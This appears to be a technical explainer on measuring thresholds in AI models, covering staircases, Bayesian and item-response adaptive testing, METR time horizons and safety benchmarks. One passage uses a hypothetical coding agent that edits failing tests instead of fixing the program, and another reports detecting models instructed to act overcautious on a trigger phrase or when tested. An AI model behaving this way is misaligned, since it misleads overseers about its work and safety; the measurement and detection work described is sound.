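The counts for the payment records could also come from a model whose response to each record is all-or-none. Suppose the model judges 40 records once at every level, always flagging a record at or above its switching point and never below it. One record switches at the first sign, 2 at the second, 6 at the third, 13 at the fourth, 12 at the fifth and 4 at the sixth, while the other 2 never switch. The numbers of records flagged at each level are then 1, 3, 9, 22, 34 and 38, as in the table.

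The slope of 1.39 then reflects only how much the records differ. Adding a fourth warning sign changes the result from unflagged to flagged for 13 of the 40 records and has no effect on the other 27, rather than making every payment 33 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

Repeating the trials distinguishes the two possibilities. Suppose the experimenter asks about each record ten times at level 4. If every record has a 55% chance of being flagged each time, only about one record in 350 will get ten identical answers, whereas if the records switch abruptly, all 40 will get ten identical answers.

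Yes/no answers cannot show whether a model's response to an item is graded or a mixture of two states. If a model flags a record as fraudulent on five tries out of ten, the record might produce middling evidence every time, close to the model's criterion. Or the model might spot the pattern completely on half the tries and miss it completely on the rest. Both would give 50% "yes" answers. To distinguish them, the experimenter needs a finer measure, such as a fraud rating from 0 to 10, the probability of the "yes" token, or a reading of the model's internal activity.

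In the simplest graded model, the readings at each stimulus level form one cluster, and the center of the cluster moves as the stimulus gets stronger. In the simplest two-state model, there are two fixed clusters, "off" and "on", and only their shares change:

f(r | x) = (1 − q(x)) f_off(r) + q(x) f_on(r)

Here r is the reading and q(x) is the share of trials in the "on" state at level x. No-signal trials show what the "off" cluster looks like, and trials with unmistakable stimuli show the "on" cluster. Without both kinds of trial, a flexible fit can put the clusters almost anywhere. Suppose that ratings average 1 without any warning signs and 9 with overwhelming ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. At the level where the average is 5, the graded model predicts ratings near 5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The two-state model predicts ratings near 1 and near 9, with hardly any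 in between and a standard deviation of about 4.

However, items with different thresholds can produce a false two-state result. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (Van Rooyen, 2026) examined a brain-research test of whether responses to a faint sound are graded or fall into two states. In the human version, the readings come from a decoder, a classifier trained on brain recordings to tell the loudest sound from silence. In the language-model version, the stimulus level is the number of clues in a text about an unnamed concept, and the decoder reads one of the model's layers. A frozen model's internal activity is the same every time it processes the same text, so trials can vary only if they use different texts.

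The human test's graded model assumes that all items share one threshold. When concepts differ in how many clues they need, a middle level is above the threshold for some and below it for others, so two clusters fit the responses better than one. Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets in which every response was graded. The unchanged test wrongly found two states in 989 of them, including 651 of the 1,000 datasets with the widest spread of thresholds. A version adapted to language models made no such errors on the same datasets, and it detected two states in 599 of 600 datasets that did have them.

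The adapted test is not ready for use, because all the two-state datasets were easy and its uncertainty intervals were too narrow in half of the graded settings. But the procedure is easy to copy. Van Rooyen fits both models to most of the trials, scores how well each predicts the rest, and then runs the entire analysis on simulated data with a known answer. Before reporting that a model "switches" between two states, researchers should check how often the analysis finds a switch in graded data with a realistic spread of items.

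### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted threshold in AI evaluation, the 50% time horizon, comes from a fit of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025), introduced the measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. This is not how long the model can work unaided, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

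As METR (2026) sets it out in a note on its modelling assumptions, the probability of success on a task that takes people time t is

P(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where σ is the logistic function, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The curve falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends heavily on the slope. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6.

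The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts each task six to eight times. METR's bootstrap resamples families, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task. It therefore adds the resampling of families and attempts to the item resampling described above.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5 (August 2025) at about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite has few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable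 with these tasks.

A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. This would happen only about 60% of the time if attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the true chance of success on each. Someone who needs a particular two-hour job done therefore learns more from trying the model on it a few times than from the horizon.

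### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

Lapses have a large effect on METR's estimates. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve, which has no lapse rate, flattens to fit these failures. METR refitted the data for Opus 4.6 after changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the refitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner, where few tasks constrain it. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. One alternative METR tried multiplies the curve by 0.995, which amounts to a fixed lapse rate of 0.5%.

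Until March 2026, a penalty for steep slopes in METR's software had a similar effect by making every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by as much as 35% and the 80% horizons rose by as much as 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, so estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

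The stimulus levels are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one third and three times a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the analysis and found that the horizons' intervals widen by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long it takes for the longest horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate.

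The choice of tasks matters more for the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, but the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

In an October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve shared by all models. They also fitted an item response model, which estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability on one scale. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

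The correction substantially changes the horizons of models that METR placed between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period, and moves some outside METR's original intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian found that both new fits predicted held-out results better on all 12 scores they used, though the gain for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, rescaled to minutes, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart may measure ability better than it measures time horizons.

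None of this shows whether the tasks resemble real work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

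Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure these estimates; they were converted from a different capability index, which may explain part of the gap. Still, METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, so a gap in this direction is unsurprising.

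### A logistic curve or an exponential one

The logistic curve is a convenient shape, and nothing about how models solve problems requires it. Holmes and Schmitt compare it with a curve that has a simple rationale. If every hour's worth of human work carries the same chance of a fatal mistake, success falls exponentially with task length:

P(t) = e^(−kt)

The only parameter is k, and the 50% horizon is ln(2)/k. The data are 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require programming. Human time for each problem is the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solution times.

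The exponential curve has no separate slope, so its 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon. Applying that ratio to Holmes and Schmitt's 50% estimates allows a comparison at both points, in hours:

| Model | 50%, exponential | 50%, logistic | 80%, exponential | 80%, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.07 | 4.28 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.95 | 3.38 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.23 | 2.57 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
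| GLM 5.1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

For GPT-5.4, the choice of curve hardly matters. For GLM 5.1, the two curves give nearly the same 50% horizon, but their 80% horizons differ by almost a factor of two. The exponential fits GLM's results very well by Holmes and Schmitt's measure, with an R² of 0.97, but that measure uses only six averages per model. It also leaves out any group of problems that the model never solved, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the hardest problems cannot count against the exponential. A high R² on so few averages is weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and anyone who needs the 80% point should test tasks near it.

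The estimated horizon depends far more on the definition of human time than on the choice of curve. For the same set of GPT-5.4 answers, the logistic 50% horizon is 2.7 hours when human time is based on the single fastest solver, 4.3 hours when it is based on the fastest five, and 107 hours when it is based on the fastest 50. The last figure is so high partly because some of those 50 solvers probably started days after the problem appeared.

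## Finding a threshold with fewer trials: staircases and adaptive testing

With fixed stimulus levels, many trials have nearly certain outcomes. In the payment example, the model flagged 1 of 40 records with one warning sign and 38 of 40 with six. Those 80 answers, a third of the total, supplied only about 9% of the information about the threshold. An adaptive procedure chooses each new level based on the previous answers, so most trials land near the threshold.

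### The simple up-down rule

The oldest adaptive procedures still in wide use are staircases. The simplest one lowers the stimulus level by one step after each response and raises it by one step after each trial without a response. Suppose an experimenter starts the payment test at six warning signs and uses a new record for every trial:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
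|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Flagged? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The level falls until the model fails to flag a record with three signs, and then moves back and forth around the threshold. The turning points, or reversals, are at 3, 5, 3, 4, 3 and 5 signs. Their average, 3.83, equals the threshold fitted to the 240 fixed-level answers, but the exact match is luck, because the standard error after twelve trials is about half a sign. Levitt's *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (1971), the standard reference on staircases, recommends continuing for at least six or eight reversals and averaging an even number of them, so that peaks and valleys count equally.

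A staircase saves more trials when the experimenter knows less about the threshold beforehand. It would need about 150 trials to match the precision of the 240 fixed trials. That saving is modest because the six fixed levels already covered the curve well. An experimenter who knew only that the threshold lay between 0 and 20 signs would have needed about 800 fixed trials, spread over all 21 levels, for the same precision. The staircase would still need about 150, plus a few to get near the threshold.

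The step size matters most at the start. Levitt considers procedures that shrink the step during the run, and warns that an initial step of half the best size wastes nearly all of the trials, while one of twice the best size reduces efficiency by only about 25%, so it is better to start with large steps when in doubt. *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (2026) uses a typical staircase for human observers. It starts with steps of 8 decibels of contrast, shrinks them after every second reversal to a minimum of 1 decibel, and stops after 50 trials. The threshold is the average of the last six reversals.

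According to Levitt, the only assumption a staircase needs is that the response rate rises steadily with the stimulus level, at least in the region tested. Levitt also worries that people will work out the rule and anticipate the next stimulus, and suggests randomly mixing the trials of two staircases to prevent this. A language model that starts every trial in an empty conversation can't anticipate the next stimulus from earlier ones. Two staircases are still a useful check if one starts far above the expected threshold and the other far below it. If they settle at different levels, the curve may not rise steadily, or the steps may be too small.

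For a single prompt at temperature 0, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval finds the jump much faster than a staircase does, and seven tests are enough to search 100 levels. A staircase is unsuitable here because it would alternate forever between the two levels on either side of the jump.

### Aiming at other points on the curve

A staircase settles at the stimulus level where steps up and down balance. Under the simple rule, the chance of a step down is the response rate p and the chance of a step up is 1 − p, so they balance when p = 0.5.

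That point is useless in a forced-choice task with two alternatives, where it is the guess rate. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, criticize an earlier study for using the simple rule in such a task to find the smallest difference in acceleration that car drivers notice. The study's staircase tended toward differences that drivers could only guess at.

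One remedy is to lower the level only after two correct answers in a row and raise it after any error. The chance of a step down is then p². The staircase settles where steps down and up are equally likely, so p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707. Requiring three correct answers in a row gives p³ = 0.5, or p = 0.794. Levitt's rules can also target points below 50%. If the level rises only after two trials in a row without a response, (1 − p)² = 0.5 and p = 0.293.

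These rules reach only certain percentages. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, removed the restriction by making the steps unequal. Let D be the step down after a response and U the step up after none. The average change is zero when

p × D = (1 − p) × U, so U / D = p / (1 − p)

For a target of 75%, U is three times D. (Kaernbach's printed equation has the two steps the wrong way around, but the rule in words is correct.) The main possibilities are:

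| Step down after | Step up after | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 response | 1 non-response | 50% |
| 2 responses in a row | 1 non-response | 70.7% |
| 3 responses in a row | 1 non-response | 79.4% |
| 1 response | 2 non-responses in a row | 29.3% |
| 1 response, 1 unit | 1 non-response, 3 units | 75% |
| 1 response, 9 units | 1 non-response, 1 unit | 10% |

The last rule suits safety tests, where a 50% rate of misbehavior is far too high to accept. Suppose a coding agent sometimes edits a failing test instead of fixing the program, and does so more often as time runs out. The stimulus level is the percentage of the time limit that has passed. The experimenter lowers the level by 9 points after each trial in which the agent edits the test, and raises it by 1 point after each trial in which it doesn't. At the level where the agent edits the test on one trial in ten, ten trials contain on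 average nine 1-point increases and one 9-point decrease. These cancel out, so the level stays where it is on average.

A staircase with a low target progresses slowly. Eighty trials near the 10% point contain only about eight cases of cheating, and chance alone changes that count by about three. Starting at 0 when the threshold is at 60 would waste about 60 trials on the way up, so the first steps should be larger. The large downward steps also introduce a small bias. The response rate over a long run averages 10%, but the curve bends upward in this region, so the average level is slightly below the true 10% point. Smaller steps reduce the bias. For a target of 1%, the ratio of step sizes is 99 to 1, and the staircase steps down only about once every 100 trials.

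In Kaernbach's simulations of 10,000 runs per condition, the weighted rule for 75% needed about 10% fewer trials than the rule of two correct answers in a row, but its simplicity is a better reason to use it. In the online message *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, Kaernbach recommends averaging all the levels after the fourth reversal, including the one that would have come next, instead of only the levels at reversals. For the twelve trials above, this gives 4.0 signs instead of 3.83.

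### Choosing the most informative level

A staircase sets the next level using only the last few answers, whereas Bayesian methods use all of them. In a Bayesian method, the experimenter starts with a probability for each possible threshold, updates these probabilities after every answer, and next tests the level where an answer should reveal the most about the threshold.

Suppose the payment model's threshold is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 warning signs, and that the slope is 1.39, as before. The model has an even chance of flagging a record with four signs. If it does, the probability that the threshold is 2 rises from 33% to 63%, and the probability that it is 6 falls to 4%. If it does not, these two probabilities are swapped. The model has a 98% chance of flagging a record with eight signs, and a flag leaves the three probabilities almost unchanged, at 34%, 34% and 32%. Only the unlikely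 result, no flag, would change them much. On average, testing the record with four signs removes 0.45 bits of uncertainty about the threshold, and testing the record with eight signs removes 0.03 bits.

QUEST, a method from 1983, tests at the threshold that currently looks most probable, which is usually close to the most informative level. Psi, from 1999, instead calculates the most informative level. For each level it could test next, it computes how much uncertainty about the threshold and slope would remain after each of the two possible answers, averages the two values weighted by the probability of each answer, and picks the level with the lowest average.

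Both methods need starting probabilities and an assumed shape for the curve. *Multisensory Integration and Sensory Substitution Across Vision, Audition, and Haptics* (2025) describes a protocol that gets the starting point from a quick first pass, in which the change in a picture, sound or touch grows from almost nothing until the participant is sure of noticing it. QUEST then starts from that level.

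A wrong assumption about lapses can do more harm than a poor starting point. In the example above, if the model did not flag the record with eight signs, the probability of the highest threshold would rise to 93%. If the real cause was an answer that ran out of output length, the method would run its next trials at the wrong levels. With an assumed lapse rate of 4%, the probability would rise only to 53%.

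*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) simulated how well such methods work with 60, 90 or 120 trials. The simulated observers judged which of two pictures was closer, and the threshold was the difference in depth that gave 75% correct answers. The paper compared fixed levels, psi, three variants of psi, and ZEST, a relative of QUEST that tests at the average of the possible thresholds.

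When accuracy rose steadily with the stimulus, every adaptive method had a median bias below 1%, while fixed levels had a bias above 3.5%. With 120 trials, the best two variants of psi were 3.6 times as precise as fixed levels. The design put fixed levels at a disadvantage, because Chopin and colleagues spread nine of them over a 3,000-fold range, with only 7 to 13 trials at each. A pilot experiment would have narrowed that range and so reduced the difference between fixed levels and the adaptive methods.

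Every method that assumed a steady rise failed for observers whose accuracy rose and then fell again. The median bias was above 4,000%, so a typical estimate was more than 40 times the true threshold. Extra trials did not help. If the assumed curve cannot fall, errors at high levels push the threshold estimate up. When Chopin and colleagues allowed the curve to fall, the median bias dropped below 5% for all methods. For the two best variants at 120 trials, this change did not make the estimates worse even when the true curve never fell.

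Letting the curve fall as well as rise made it harder to detect observers who were guessing, probably because such a curve can fit a chance bump in the guesses. With curves that could only rise, every method found a measurable threshold for a random responder at most 1.1% of the time. With curves that could also fall, fixed levels did so in more than half of the simulations and ordinary psi in more than a fifth. The two best variants and ZEST did so about 4% of the time with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120.

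Language models that ignore the stimulus pose the same problem. In a forced-choice task, a staircase aimed at 75% reveals them. Guessing right half the time produces as many 1-unit steps down as 3-unit steps up, so the level climbs until it reaches the end of the scale. *Effect of an auditory static distractor on the perception of an auditory moving target* (2025) reports a similar case with a person, whose repeated errors led the procedure to request a sound moving at negative speed. The experimenters excluded those runs. A yes/no staircase aimed at 50% doesn't reveal a model that answers yes at random half the time, because the level wanders and the average of its reversals can be mistaken for a threshold.

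### Adaptive testing without a physical scale

Benchmark questions and harmful requests have no contrast or count of warning signs to raise by one step. Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, gets around this by estimating each item's difficulty from the results of many test takers. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

P(pass) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ is the ability of the model under test and β is the difficulty of the item. A model passes half the time when the two are equal, so its ability is its threshold on the difficulty scale. Fitting finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models passed which items. Only the difference between θ and β affects the chance of passing, so the experimenter has to choose a zero point, such as the average ability of the models. Both are measured in logits, and raising a model's ability by one logit multiplies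 its odds of passing an item by about 2.7.

An item tells most about a model that passes it half the time. If ability rises by a small amount δ, the pass probability p rises by p(1 − p)δ. The random variance of a single answer is also p(1 − p). Information is the square of the change per unit of ability divided by the variance, so it equals p(1 − p). The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. For a standard error of 0.3 logits, an experimenter needs:

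| Pass rate on each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 124 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

An adaptive test therefore estimates the ability, gives the most informative remaining item, updates the estimate, and repeats. Many tests use a second form of the model, P = σ(a(θ − β)), in which items also differ in their discrimination a, the steepness of their curves. The information becomes a²p(1 − p), so an item with twice the usual discrimination gives more information at a 90% pass rate (0.36) than an ordinary item does at 50% (0.25).

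Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this second form to track language models during training. They estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 other models. On MMLU, their adaptive test used one-fiftieth as many questions as random sampling, but gave smoother training curves and better predicted how models ranked on a related benchmark. The curves were smoother because items were chosen adaptively, and the predictions were better because models were scored by ability instead of accuracy. Many of the questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

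### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

A fixed set of items stops being informative once models pass nearly all of them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus and Qwen Plus, which score 91.3% and 90.4% on the science benchmark GPQA but differ by more than 20% on a harder version. The paper's method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for items that a given model passes about half the time and places them on a Rasch scale.

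The method covers four behaviors, each with its own scale: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with constraints, and resisting sycophancy when the user applies pressure over several turns. Wang and colleagues built items by adding complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection, to basic requests. Nine open-weight reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered each item 40 times. Items stayed in the set if at least one model passed them between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per behavior.

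A new model first takes an adaptive test on these items. If its ability lies outside the range of the reference models, a search program writes new items for it. Much like a staircase, the program tends to add more complications after an item that is too easy and fewer after one that is too hard. The reference models then answer the new items, which places those items on the existing scale.

When Wang and colleagues removed any one reference model and refitted the scale, the order of item difficulties barely changed (the lowest rank correlation was 0.978), and the removed model's ability moved by at most 0.08 logits. The search worked in most cases, and stronger models received harder items.

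The Rasch model fits less well. On the items the search found, the pass rates it predicted typically missed the observed rates by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the AI model and the behavior. Sampling error with 40 trials would explain only about 8 points. The fit was worst for a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests. It refused the items chosen by the search about half the time, but the Rasch model predicted an average refusal rate of 83%. The Rasch model gives each item a single difficulty, so it can't account for requests that are hard for one AI model and easy for another.

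Wang and colleagues then tested five models from other families, for a total of 20 combinations of model and behavior. Seven of these fell outside the range of the reference models, including three of the five for refusing harmful requests. The adaptive estimates were noticeably worse for those seven. For refusal by Falcon-H1R-7B, the adaptive test estimated ability at 4.91 logits, compared with 3.60 from the full set of items and 3.28 from the full set plus 47 new items. The model was also the worst of the five at answering harmless requests, so its high refusal estimate may reflect a tendency to refuse almost anything.

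The reported standard errors, between 0.02 and 0.05 logits after the new items were added, are too small. For sycophancy, the final estimate for Phi-4-reasoning-plus was 2.96 with the full original set but 2.35 with only the items from the adaptive test. The standard errors are calculated as if the item difficulties were exact and the Rasch model fit the data.

All the models in the experiment are small, and the scale would be difficult to apply to frontier models. A reference model 3 logits weaker than the target would pass the target's 50% items only about twice in 40 tries, which is too few to measure their difficulty well, so stronger reference models would be necessary. Language models also wrote many of the items and judged most of the answers, and repeating the trials does not remove their biases.

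### Adaptive safety tests on 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether selecting items adaptively reduces the testing needed on existing safety benchmarks. They collected answers from up to 192 language models to more than 5,000 items in eight benchmarks. Each model answered each item it was given once, at temperature 0.

Discrimination varied about tenfold between items within every benchmark, which violates a central assumption of the Rasch model, that all items discriminate equally. At the same pass rate, some items therefore carry roughly a hundred times as much information as others. Wang and colleagues chose the Rasch model because its item difficulties should not depend on which AI systems are tested, but that advantage requires equal discrimination.

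Selecting the items with the highest discrimination is risky because some of them appear to discriminate well only by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items of a benchmark using one half, and checked them on the other. With an ordinary fit, these items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench. A fit that pulled extreme values toward the average raised this to 68%. The same check is worth running whenever items are selected using a few dozen models.

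On three of the benchmarks, estimates of a model's full score from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random items. Using ten items instead of the whole benchmark reduces the amount of testing by 97–99%. The advantage over random selection shrank quickly, to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A likely reason is that a random sample represents the benchmark better as it grows, while a score predicted from ability keeps any error caused by the statistical model's poor fit. For a combined score over all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive items were as accurate as about 55 random ones.

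A fixed short test is often a good compromise, since all its items can run at once. Three fixed 25-item tests estimated the three main traits behind the results, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The tests' errors were 24%, 15% and 3% lower than those of random tests.

The three traits also limit what a single ability can mean. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of around −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. An adaptive test of "safety" that mixed these items would estimate a single threshold, even though models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones.

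Item difficulties can also help reveal models that behave differently when tested. If a model fails easy items and passes hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable even if its total score is normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious either on one category of harm or whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A check for improbable patterns caught 90% of the runs with the first instruction and 97% with the second, and wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary models with a higher ability. Comparing ability with an earlier measurement caught 84% of those. These models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to hide its behavior would probably be harder to catch. Adaptive tests are poorly suited to the pattern check because they favor items that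 the model has about a 50% chance of passing, and neither a pass nor a fail is surprising on such items.

### Setting the strength of an intervention

Experimenters can also use an adaptive method to set up an experiment. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied how models recover from being pushed off topic. While a model answered a question, they added a direction representing an unrelated concept to its internal activity. Weak steering has hardly any effect and strong steering produces nonsense, so for each concept they needed the strength at which a judge model would give the first attempt an average score of 30 out of 100.

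They found it by probabilistic bisection, a version of the midpoint search that tolerates noisy answers. In its standard form, the search assigns a probability to every possible strength and tests the point with half the probability on each side. Suppose the score there is above 30, which suggests that the steering should be stronger, and suppose such results are right 70% of the time. Ordinary bisection would discard all the weaker strengths, but probabilistic bisection gives them 30% of the probability and the stronger ones 70%, so later results can correct a mistake.

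The calibration was approximate, because most answers were either on topic or completely off topic, and few scored near 30. The average for Llama-3.3-70B was 26.3, which is reasonably close to 30. Setting the strength separately for each concept helped. The model restarted its answer in 7.4% of trials, compared with at most 2.7% when every concept had the same strength.

McKenzie and colleagues calibrated steering strength using the score, which falls as steering gets stronger, rather than the restarts they wanted to study. Restarts were most common at a strength slightly below the threshold and rarer on both sides, so a search that targeted the restart rate could have moved away from the peak in either direction.

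### When fixed levels are better

Published experiments that run a classical staircase on a language model are hard to find, even though *Psychlab* brought threshold measurement to artificial agents in 2018. This is probably partly because trials are cheap, so there is less reason to reduce their number. If a call takes 20 seconds, 150 staircase trials in sequence take 50 minutes, while 240 trials at fixed levels can run at the same time and finish in 20 seconds. Adaptive methods make more sense when each trial takes a lot of time or money, such as an agent task that takes hours or an answer that a human expert must grade.

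Running many short staircases in parallel combines the two approaches. Running a twelve-trial staircase for each of forty payment records, for example, would take only twelve rounds of calls and would give a rough threshold for every record. A single staircase that uses a new record on every trial gives only the overall threshold.

Adaptive selection also saves few trials when the experimenter can read the probability of "yes" from the model's output, because one call then gives the response rate for that stimulus. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* simply generates many stimuli close to the point where the model switches from one answer to the other.

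Fixed levels are safer when the shape of the curve matters. In *Slope bias of psychometric functions derived from adaptive data*, Kaernbach shows that curves fitted to staircase data give sound thresholds but biased slopes, because each answer influences which levels come next. At a level well below the threshold, a response sends the staircase even lower, but it soon returns and collects more answers at that level, which dilute the unusual one. A non-response sends it up toward the threshold, where it may stay, so a measured response rate that is too low remains uncorrected. The reverse happens above the threshold, and the fitted curve tends to be too steep. If fixed levels would take too many trials, Levitt suggests running two staircases with different targets, such as 29.3% and 70.7%, and calculating the slope from the distance between their thresholds.

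A staircase can fail on a scale where the response rate rises and then falls. In the risk-aversion example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, success was 54% at levels −3 and 1 and close to 100% between them. A simple staircase that starts at −1 moves down to about −3 and never finds the second threshold near 1. One that starts at 2, where success is 17%, raises the level after most trials and runs off the top of the scale. A written pressure ladder with two rungs in the wrong order can similarly trap a staircase. A pilot with widely spaced levels will show where the curve rises, and a staircase can then run within that range.

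## Perceptual thresholds measured in neural networks

For about a decade, researchers have measured thresholds in image-recognition networks using stimuli with physical or numerical units, such as degrees of rotation or percentages of contrast. More recently, they have done the same with language models. Most of these studies also compare the networks with people.

### Early measurements, 2016 to 2018

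In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) plotted the accuracy of five image classifiers against the strength of a single change to the image, and called the results item-response curves. For each category of object, they started with the picture that the network classified most confidently, then in many small steps blurred it, covered part of it, rotated the object or altered the contrast. Because the network performed best on the starting picture, any drop in accuracy came from the change.

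The curves showed failures that an average score would hide. When objects shrank to 20% of their original size, their structure was still clear to the eye, but the networks picked the matching picture out of two only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. All five networks followed the same trends, which RichardWebster and colleagues attribute to the networks' shared training data. The curves are smoothed averages rather than fitted psychometric functions, so readers have to estimate thresholds from the plot.

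DeepMind's *Psychlab* (2018) put a simulated computer monitor inside a 3D game, where people and artificial agents do the same tasks and answer by looking at a target. Its staircase draws each trial at random from the current level, the next harder level or an easier one. It moves up when accuracy at the harder level reaches 75%, and down when accuracy at the current level falls below 50%. The agents learn each task from rewards, so the staircase also serves as a training curriculum. The easier trials keep an agent from forgetting what it has learned and supply data for the lower part of the psychometric curve.

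In the test of visual acuity, the observer reported which way the gap in a small ring faced. The agent UNREAL, which received images of 84 × 84 pixels, needed larger rings than a person who saw the screen at the same resolution. The images therefore contained information the agent did not use, and *Psychlab* suggests the network lost it by skipping pixels between layers. UNREAL was also worse than the person at moderate contrasts but better at the lowest ones.

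In these measurements, UNREAL learned faster about large targets than small ones, so the researchers gave it a view that kept more detail in the center, roughly as the human eye does. Its scores then improved on all eight levels of a laser-tag game. The human data are much weaker because they come from one expert observer, who was also an author of the paper.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks on the same task, using 82,880 human trials across twelve kinds of image degradation. People and networks did about equally well on pictures in grayscale or with altered colors. People were slightly better at low contrast, and much better with noise, blur and rotation.

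As the signal weakened, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, but the networks increasingly favored a few. With strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every picture. A network that does this correctly classifies nearly every bottle but only about one picture in 16 overall, so a noise threshold measured only with bottles would make it look superhuman.

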